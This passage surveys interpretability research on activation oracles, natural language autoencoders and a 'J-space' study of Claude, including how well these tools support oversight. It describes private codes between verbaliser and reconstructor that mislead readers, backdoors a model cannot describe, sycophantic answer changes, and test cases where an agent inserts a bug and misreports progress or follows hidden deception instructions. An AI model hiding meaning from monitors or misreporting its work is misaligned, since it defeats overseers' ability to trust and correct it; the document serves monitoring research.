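A model given only activations might still answer from the text by first reconstructing it. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama model, which matched or beat the LatentQA-trained model on four of the six kinds of question. It did worse on athletes' sports (76% against 84%) and playing positions (58% against 66%). This shows that activations contain enough of the text to answer most of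 these questions, but not that LatentQA-trained models reconstruct the text to answer them.

A fairer test needs facts that the target model knows and the answering model doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and so on, and trained only the target model on their biographies. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA-trained model named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right only 3% of the time, so it had mostly been guessing from the name. When the names and the facts were both made up, every method scored zero. This last result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the answering model would have had to produce invented words it had never seen.

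The researchers also reversed the roles and trained only the answering model on the made-up people. It then gave the correct facts about them 12% to 45% of the time, even though the target model had not been trained on them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers must have been correct by chance. Even so, an answer that seems to describe what the target model has learned can come from the answering model's own training.

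Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles, giving the target model only "My name is" followed by a name. Among the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never trained on these people, and the name no longer hinted at the answer, so some of the information probably came from the activations. The Taboo result supports this, because rebuilding the prompt would not reveal the secret word.

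Even when an oracle does use the activations, it may infer something that the target model never inferred. A summary of the oracle work by Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user without combining them. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine them itself and answer that the user is Irish. Linear probes carry less of this risk because they can do so little computation.

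### Vague answers and inventions

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), a study from the research training programme MATS, tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models on problems unlike their training data. The answers were often too vague to check, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, the answers were confident but made up. The study attributes many of the apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the words near an activation and paraphrases them. We should expect this from a model trained to reproduce nearby text in 60% of its training examples.

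The researchers designed three tasks where text inversion cannot help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them:

- The target model read an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to give the answer before the model wrote it. It produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- The target model changed its answer to please the user, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user had not influenced.
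- The target model worked on a puzzle with a key fact missing, and the oracle could not identify what was confusing it.

For the missing-fact task, the researchers also compared activations from identical words in a complete and an incomplete version of a problem. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases. The activations should have carried some trace of the surrounding problem, but the oracle's answers hardly depended on which version they came from.

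The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason. When the oracle's answer changed correctly, it mostly repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations. An oracle made from Qwen3 has also learned the same facts as Qwen3, so when it describes what Qwen3 withholds on subjects that Chinese models censor, it may be repeating those facts rather than reading them from the activations.

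The oracles could detect weak steering. They detected an added vector before it visibly affected the text, so they could not have inferred it from nearby words. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a related experiment without a separate oracle in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added a concept's vector to a model's own activations and asked the model about it. Karvonen and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models can sometimes report that they are being steered and name the concept. This counts as evidence only if the model does both, because a model that tends to agree with the questioner may say yes when nothing has been added, and steering towards a concept can make the model mention it whether or not it has detected anything.

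### Improved oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues responded to the criticism in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) by changing how oracles are trained. They suspected that the LatentQA questions encouraged vague answers and guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the information needed to answer them. To create new training data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also took the nearby-text examples from the target model's own writing, used five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the program adds the activations.

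AObench, a set of 11 tests built to measure the effect, includes Taboo and several tasks based on the MATS study. One test takes activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, so an oracle that only recovers the words would fail.

| Oracle for Qwen3-8B | AObench score (0 = chance) |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| Original with the target model's own text for the nearby-text task | 0.274 |
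| Original with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

A combined score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and one for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 again means chance. The new oracles are clearly better, but their answers are still often vague. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial. They also warn that the models used to grade open answers are noisy. Much of AObench, like the new training questions, is about a model's reasoning, so the gains may be smaller on other subjects.

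They also argue that the earlier tests made oracles look worse than they were. Oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle was right only half the time, which is chance. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the answer was flattering, and ranking the cases by that probability gave a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The bias toward "No" can explain only part of the MATS result, because the MATS researchers also tried such a ranking on their own task and got 0.60 at best.

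The oracle also did better with more activations. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score beat that of Qwen3-8B, which answered the same question from the full text.

Asking the same question several times can also filter out made-up answers. In the Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold. This method works when the oracle's guesses vary, so it would not have helped with the arithmetic problems, where the oracle kept returning the same wrong numbers.

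For a single, well-defined question, a linear probe remains the better choice. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them, and an oracle takes far more compute to run. Oracles are more useful for open questions, such as why a model changed its answer, where nobody has labels to train a probe. Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations without labelled answers, to be a better starting point for future oracles.

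They also trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. This is the comparison that matters most for monitoring, but they ran it only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, a researcher could still use an oracle to check whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but an overseer who can already read the text would learn little more from the oracle.

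## How can activations be put into words without labelled answers?

To train an activation oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, so they must already have some idea of what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead checks a description against the activation itself. One language model describes the activation in ordinary text, and a second model, which receives only that text, tries to rebuild the activation. The description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, using the small open model Qwen3-8B.

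### Describing and rebuilding

The model that describes the activation is called the verbaliser, and the model that rebuilds it from the description is called the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, in which the activation replaces one word's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its vector at the last position into an estimate of the activation.

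If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's estimate, the loss that training reduces is the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the NLA learns about its direction and ignores its original length.

An untrained copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it responds to one with nonsense. To give training a warm start, the researchers cut ordinary texts at random points, save the activation at each cut, and have Claude Opus 4.5 read the text up to that point and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Opus never receives the activation, so its summaries are unchecked guesses about what the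 activation contains.

After the warm start, the two models train together. For each activation in a batch, the verbaliser writes one or more descriptions and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with each update changing its weights slightly to bring its estimates closer to the true activations. The verbaliser is harder to train because it outputs separate words, and backpropagation can't pass through the choice of a word. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, which makes outputs that score well more likely. If the verbaliser writes four descriptions of one activation and they lead to errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30, the average error is 0.25, so the update makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to how it wrote after the warm start.

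The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with that of always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (error of the NLA) / (error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes many more steps than the one before.

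The descriptions also became more informative as FVE rose. The researchers used five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, and scores improved for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they measure progress during training but can't be used to determine whether an NLA reveals anything that the text doesn't.

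### What the loss rewards

The loss rewards any text that the reconstructor can turn into the right vector, even if that text is false or unreadable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

A description can score well without explaining anything by copying the input. The target model produced the activation from a text, so a reconstructor built from the same model can produce something similar if it receives that text again. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the input. They are limited to under 500 tokens, so they can't reproduce all of the longer training texts, but a short quotation may be enough. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor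 for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for fully trained NLAs, although the models and layers differ. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything beyond the last few words of the input.

The loss can also fail to reward an informative description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, where activations point right, left, up or down with equal probability. Suppose the description is only "horizontal", which rules out half of the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without a description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and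 2 for right, left, up and down, which also average 2, so the description doesn't reduce the expected error.

Two experiments show that a description can accurately identify an activation while getting its content wrong. Chalnev generated descriptions for 1,000 activations, rebuilt each activation from its description, and found that the rebuilt activation's nearest match was the correct original 95.7% of the time. But for a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. The verbaliser correctly described a female character giving counted objects to someone, but made up the other details.

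Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of a released NLA to test which of two descriptions gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The right description won all 320 comparisons when the alternative described an activation from a different conversation, but only 60.2% when the alternative was a fluent copy with one false claim. The second result has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment treated the NLA's own description as the true one, though it may also have contained false claims. A human reader would be in a worse position than the reconstructor, because people can't compare a description with the activation.

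### Hidden codes

If the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, people who read the words in their ordinary sense would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the descriptions contained a code that depended on exact wording or order, these changes would lower FVE sharply. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered FVE substantially, but those changes also remove content, so the result is weak evidence about codes. Denamganaï reached a similar result with a different measure. When an unrelated model reworded a description, the loss was only 2.1% of the distance to the description of another activation.

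The warm start probably does much to keep the text readable. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would lead to hidden codes even with a warm start, though they haven't observed this.

However, paraphrasing preserves what a description claims, so these tests could miss a code made of false claims. If a verbaliser always wrote "river" when the text mentioned a road, and the reconstructor learned to treat rivers as roads, it might do just as well with the French translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports codes of this general kind in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructions came to depend on false wording.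 Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This swap seems a better test than paraphrasing and worth running on the NLAs for Claude.

### True themes, false details

False claims are common in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check them against the texts. For a text about Korean historical records, the description had the right subject but also named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. This error was typical, as the texts supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least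 related to the subject.

Lek and colleagues measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. They found that the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. Still, another model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The 76% to 93% range may overstate how many claims are wrong, because a claim that the text doesn't support can still be correct about the activation, for example when it describes what the model predicts will come next.

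Dingeto's audit of the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B suggests why details are unreliable. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, since the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. But linear probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many of the details were probably not available at that layer and position. A verbaliser trained on detailed summaries will tend to supply details anyway, and the loss hardly penalises wrong guesses.

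In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although we might expect it to fall because true claims help the reconstructor more. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, false or unsupported claims and writing defects increased as FVE improved. The difference could come from the models, the training or the judges, and no study has yet separated these.

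### Changing the warm start

Because the warm start relies on another model's guesses, an NLA might just repeat that model's ideas. Lek and colleagues cite an independent study that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by altering the summaries. In one version, every summary ended with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. In another version, metaphors within the summaries expressed a love of Carthage. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill.

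The third version was more damaging. The researchers asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was related to the text but false, then compared the resulting NLA with a normal one:

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
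| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text. The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one wrote almost nothing true. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the text's last words correctly even when told to make everything up, and the part of a description about the final token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained on that part alone reached 0.67.

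The study used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often: 64% of its claims about themes are true, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the table. Reconstruction scores therefore can't be used to choose the more truthful of two NLAs, at least across different models.

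### Deciding which claims to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring positions. They tested the second rule by describing the last ten positions of each text and counting how often each claim about the final position had appeared earlier. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. They also tried using the reconstructor to check claims, by deleting one at a time and measuring the change in error. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

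All of these rules come from claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter most to an overseer are about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked this way. Repetition may be a less reliable sign that these claims are true, because the same verbaliser describes every position, and a tendency it learned in training could produce the same false statement many times.

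The researchers treat descriptions as sources of hypotheses and test them by other means. When descriptions suggested that Claude took an English-writing user for a Russian speaker, the researchers found faulty training data that could explain it. They can also test a description directly by editing it, for instance by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", then using the reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each version and steering the model with the difference between the two activations. In a rhyming couplet, this changed the word Claude rhymed with in about half of the attempts.

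### Attempts to reduce false claims

One way to reduce false claims is to penalise them during training. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and some possible continuations, then score the accuracy of each description. When they added this score to the reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA invented a club at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty wrote of a "likely university setting". Using the score only for 50 extra steps at the end worked better, because accuracy improved substantially and vagueness rose only a little. However, the NLA became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activation.

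A judge that reads the text can correct only claims that can be checked against the text or its continuations. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might leave "right" and "up" about equally likely, so the word "horizontal" now helps and earns a reward. The share of false or unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the descriptions remained about as useful overall.

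Dingeto proposes training the target model itself so that chosen facts remain easy for a linear probe to find. This removed the private codes in the artificial stories. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, probes could then read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbaliser stated it correctly less than half the time. Developers would also have to decide in advance which facts matter, and avoiding that decision is much of the appeal of an NLA.

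Longer training doesn't improve every result. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests over 500 training steps, and results on all of them improved during the first 100. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention how Qwen might have solved a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Recovery of a secret word or an added concept continued to improve for most of the run. So an auditor can't assume that the version with the best FVE is the best one for a given question.

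### Cost

Raising the FVE of an NLA for Google's Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each (576 GPU-hours), not counting the warm start. Anthropic has released trained NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which researchers can use through Neuronpedia instead of training their own.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for signals that predict which positions are worth describing, and its experiment required 4.7 million descriptions.

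Another option is to average neighbouring activations and describe the result. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works better for some kinds of information than for others. When Qwen had made up a fact because a tool was broken, signs of this were spread across the whole made-up passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the averaging window grew wider than the passage. A secret word showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging over even a few positions diluted it.

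### Inferring too much or missing too much

Like an oracle, the verbaliser may work out things that the target model never did. Chalnev points out that if it can guess from an activation that the text is a mathematics problem, it might solve the problem while writing the description, and a reader could not tell which model had solved it. This risk is smaller for an NLA than for an oracle in one respect, because nobody asks the NLA a question that could hint at the answer. An oracle that confirms a user is Russian may be guessing from the question, whereas a verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted has no question to guess from.

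Linear tools carry less of this risk, but they can miss information that does not lie along a direction, which an NLA could in principle read. So far, there is more evidence of NLAs missing information that linear tools find. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and used an NLA to describe the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, the description never contained the exact number, while a linear probe on the same activations always identified the first digit. Probes also beat the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, where probes scored 88.5% and descriptions 72.5% using a single activation. As with oracles, a probe is better for a question known in advance, and an NLA is more useful when an auditor has a strange transcript and does not yet know what to ask.

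Some evidence suggests that the descriptions contain more information than the model gives when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might not have needed the descriptions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a model had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect another model's behaviour. The predictor could consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several such tools, including NLAs, were no more helpful than reading the transcript alone.

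NLA training might still be useful preparation for oracles, as Bauer and colleagues expect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on Opus 4.6, oracles that started from an NLA's verbaliser did better than one trained on questions alone. Training first on nearby text instead was often as good and needed less compute.

A model may be unable to put some of what it represents into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off only by a particular trigger in the input. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of that model could have the same gap and still produce a description as fluent as any other.

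## What do the readings show about how models compute?

Claude plans ahead, guesses things about the user and works through intermediate steps without writing any of this down. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers changed an activation and the output changed to match. In a few other cases, they traced the behaviour to a cause they could check separately.

### A rhyme, a tool result and a wrong guess

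Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe the activation at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and the description mentioned a rabbit. But the verbaliser could have produced that from the carrot alone, so they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered Claude with the resulting difference in activations, at the line break only.

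A strong enough edit to the activation at the line break made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings for the next line, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit broke the rhyme as well as replacing "rabbit". It worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may have more influence at another layer, or it may be spread across the activations at several positions. The experiment shows that the activation at the line break influences how the next line ends, but Claude may not have a complete plan there.

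Claude also calculates some answers before it needs them. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492, but Claude reported 491. It had already worked out 491 itself, and when it wrote its report, it attended to that answer instead of the tool's. A user would naturally assume the number came from the tool.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In these, the descriptions of Claude's internal representations mentioned the language well before Claude wrote anything in it. In the Russian transcript, Claude took the user for a Russian speaker. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", so the switch to Russian did not depend on that word.

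The researchers found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would do better if it guessed the user's native language from small cues and answered in it. This explanation is convincing, though retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be a stronger test.

### Reporting and holding a concept

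Each of these cases is about one behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes a more general claim, that the J-space works as a shared store for the concepts a model is thinking with. The researchers tested for five properties that scientists associate with conscious thought in people: the model should be able to report what is in the store, control it deliberately, reason with it silently and use it for many purposes, and routine processing should carry on without it. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

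To test how Claude reports its internal state, the researchers asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens reading, and Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". The way the J-lens is calculated partly guarantees this result.

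In another experiment, the researchers told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read the message. They wrote the beginning of Claude's reply themselves, including a claim to have noticed a thought. Claude named lightning only when the reply called for it, which suggests that the vector doesn't simply make Claude say the word immediately. The experiment worked in most trials across many concepts. Because the researchers had written the claim of noticing, the test shows that Claude can name a planted concept, but not that it can tell when someone has planted one.

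To test deliberate control, researchers asked Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens word in a range of layers was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

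Claude's control over its representations is imperfect. When told to ignore a concept, Claude represented it less often than when told to think about it, but more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. People have the same trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. Mentioning a concept could also have almost as much effect as asking Claude to focus on it, so some of the apparent control may be priming. Priming can't explain the arithmetic, because neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt.

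### Reasoning silently

Swaps like the one from "spider" to "ant" worked as often on Opus 4.5 as on Sonnet 4.5, and less often (54% of trials) on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" vector may already contain a bit of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly and no reasoning is involved. If that were so, both swaps should work at the same layers.

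The separation may be less clear in other models. Neel Nanda replicated the study on Qwen 3.6 27B and confirmed its core claims, as he describes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). On some of the prompts he examined, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He still finds the case for intermediate reasoning convincing overall, partly because of examples in which the concept and the answer have less in common.

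One of those examples is another rhyming couplet, which begins "The soldier marched into the night". Before Claude began the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so Claude had been choosing earlier words to suit the planned ending. This agrees with the rabbit result, which came from a different method and a different Claude model.

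The readings show the order of the steps in mental arithmetic. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed about 8% later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these depths matter for the calculation.

None of this rules out that other parts of the activation do the same job. The researchers therefore built vectors for concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about each concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part:

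| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vector | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for 6–7% of the variance in the vectors for naming and 10–15% in those for two-step questions. In the last row, the researchers held the J-lens values for the concept at their levels from an unmodified run, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect. So Claude mainly uses the smaller J-space component on these tasks.

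### Reusing a concept

If the J-space is a shared store, many later computations should be able to read the same vector. To test this, the researchers took prompts asking for France's capital, language or continent and replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in the same way each time. Claude answered with China's capital, language and continent.

In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times (40%), or 101 times (53%) at double strength. Both rates are well below what the France example suggests. The swap failed most often when the original concept had only a weak J-lens vector. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them within it along directions that don't match the single-word vectors.

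### What Claude does without the J-space

Swapping "Spanish" for "French" didn't stop Claude from writing fluent Spanish or from noticing a French sentence inserted into a Spanish passage. In that experiment, the language appeared in the readings whatever the task.

Another experiment found information that enters the J-space only when the task calls for it. Claude read passages with line breaks at a regular width, and had to do one of three things:

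- When it continued the passage, it broke the lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks.
- When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the text. The same swap changed the answer to "65".
- When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions. The swap changed the answer to "S", for a number in the sixties.

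Claude must be keeping track of line length in all three cases, since it breaks lines correctly. But the length seems to enter the J-space only when Claude has to state it or do something further with it. The results were similar across 11 passages.

The researchers call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic". This can become circular if the only evidence that a task is automatic is that the swap doesn't disrupt it. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space, and they haven't found the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space.

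### Removing the J-space

The researchers then removed the J-space's contents. At every position, across a band of layers, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left out the vectors for the ten most likely next words, so that Claude could still say what it was about to say. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero at the strongest setting, which covered the widest band of layers.

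Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on judging whether sentences were grammatical and whether reviews were positive, and on finding answers in a passage. But it got much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, writing sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and answering trivia questions, and fell well below the ordinary Haiku 4.5.

The researchers say the tasks that survive the ablation need only simple classification, comparison or recall, while the others need Claude to form an idea of the context and generate text from it. That fits most of the list, but the ablation harms performance on trivia questions and not on multiple-choice knowledge questions, though both test factual recall. Only the multiple-choice questions supply possible answers, so the ablation may interfere with producing an answer as well as with reasoning.

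On school mathematics problems, the ablation did much less damage when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Written steps seem to replace part of what the J-space does, as we would expect if the J-space holds intermediate results. On ordinary text, Claude stayed fluent but lost track of things it had inferred. For example, it might miss the topic of a medical paper and continue with something more generic.

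### Limited capacity and a band of layers

The figure of about 25 active J-lens vectors overstates the number of separate ideas. The researchers gave Claude lists of 80 words. At each comma, they checked which of the words were in the J-lens's top 25 at any layer in the J-space's working range. When the words were unrelated, about six of those Claude had already read were present, with only one or two at any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including animals Claude had not read yet, evidently because it was representing the category through many related words. When the list changed from animals to colours, colour words took over after one item.

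The working range runs from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the network. Within this range, the same word tends to stay at the top of the readings over several positions, which suggests that it represents something more lasting than the current word. The readings after this range mostly show the next word Claude will write.

Within this range, the blocks that process each position amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads, which carry information between positions, also copies J-space content forward more faithfully than other content. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which Claude reported a planted concept fell from 54% to 9%, while its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Switching off the same number of random heads left the reports intact.

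### Training what the model would say

If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to put into words, then changing what it would say if asked should change how it reasons when nobody asks. An experiment tested this prediction with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers took 10,000 tasks from Claude's training environments, had Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut it off at a random point. Then they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get the answers, they gave Haiku 20 principles from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and asked it to apply the relevant ones. They removed the principles from the final training examples and trained Haiku to write only the answers. They never trained it on a better way to carry out the task.

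In the tests, nobody asked for a reflection and Haiku didn't write one. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, put one into the code itself and now had to report its progress. The other had 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for instance by exaggerating legal risks to increase a lawyer's fees. In both, 0 was the most honest score and 1 the most dishonest:

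| Version of Haiku 4.5 | Invented bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, ethics-related vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After reflection training, ethics-related vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

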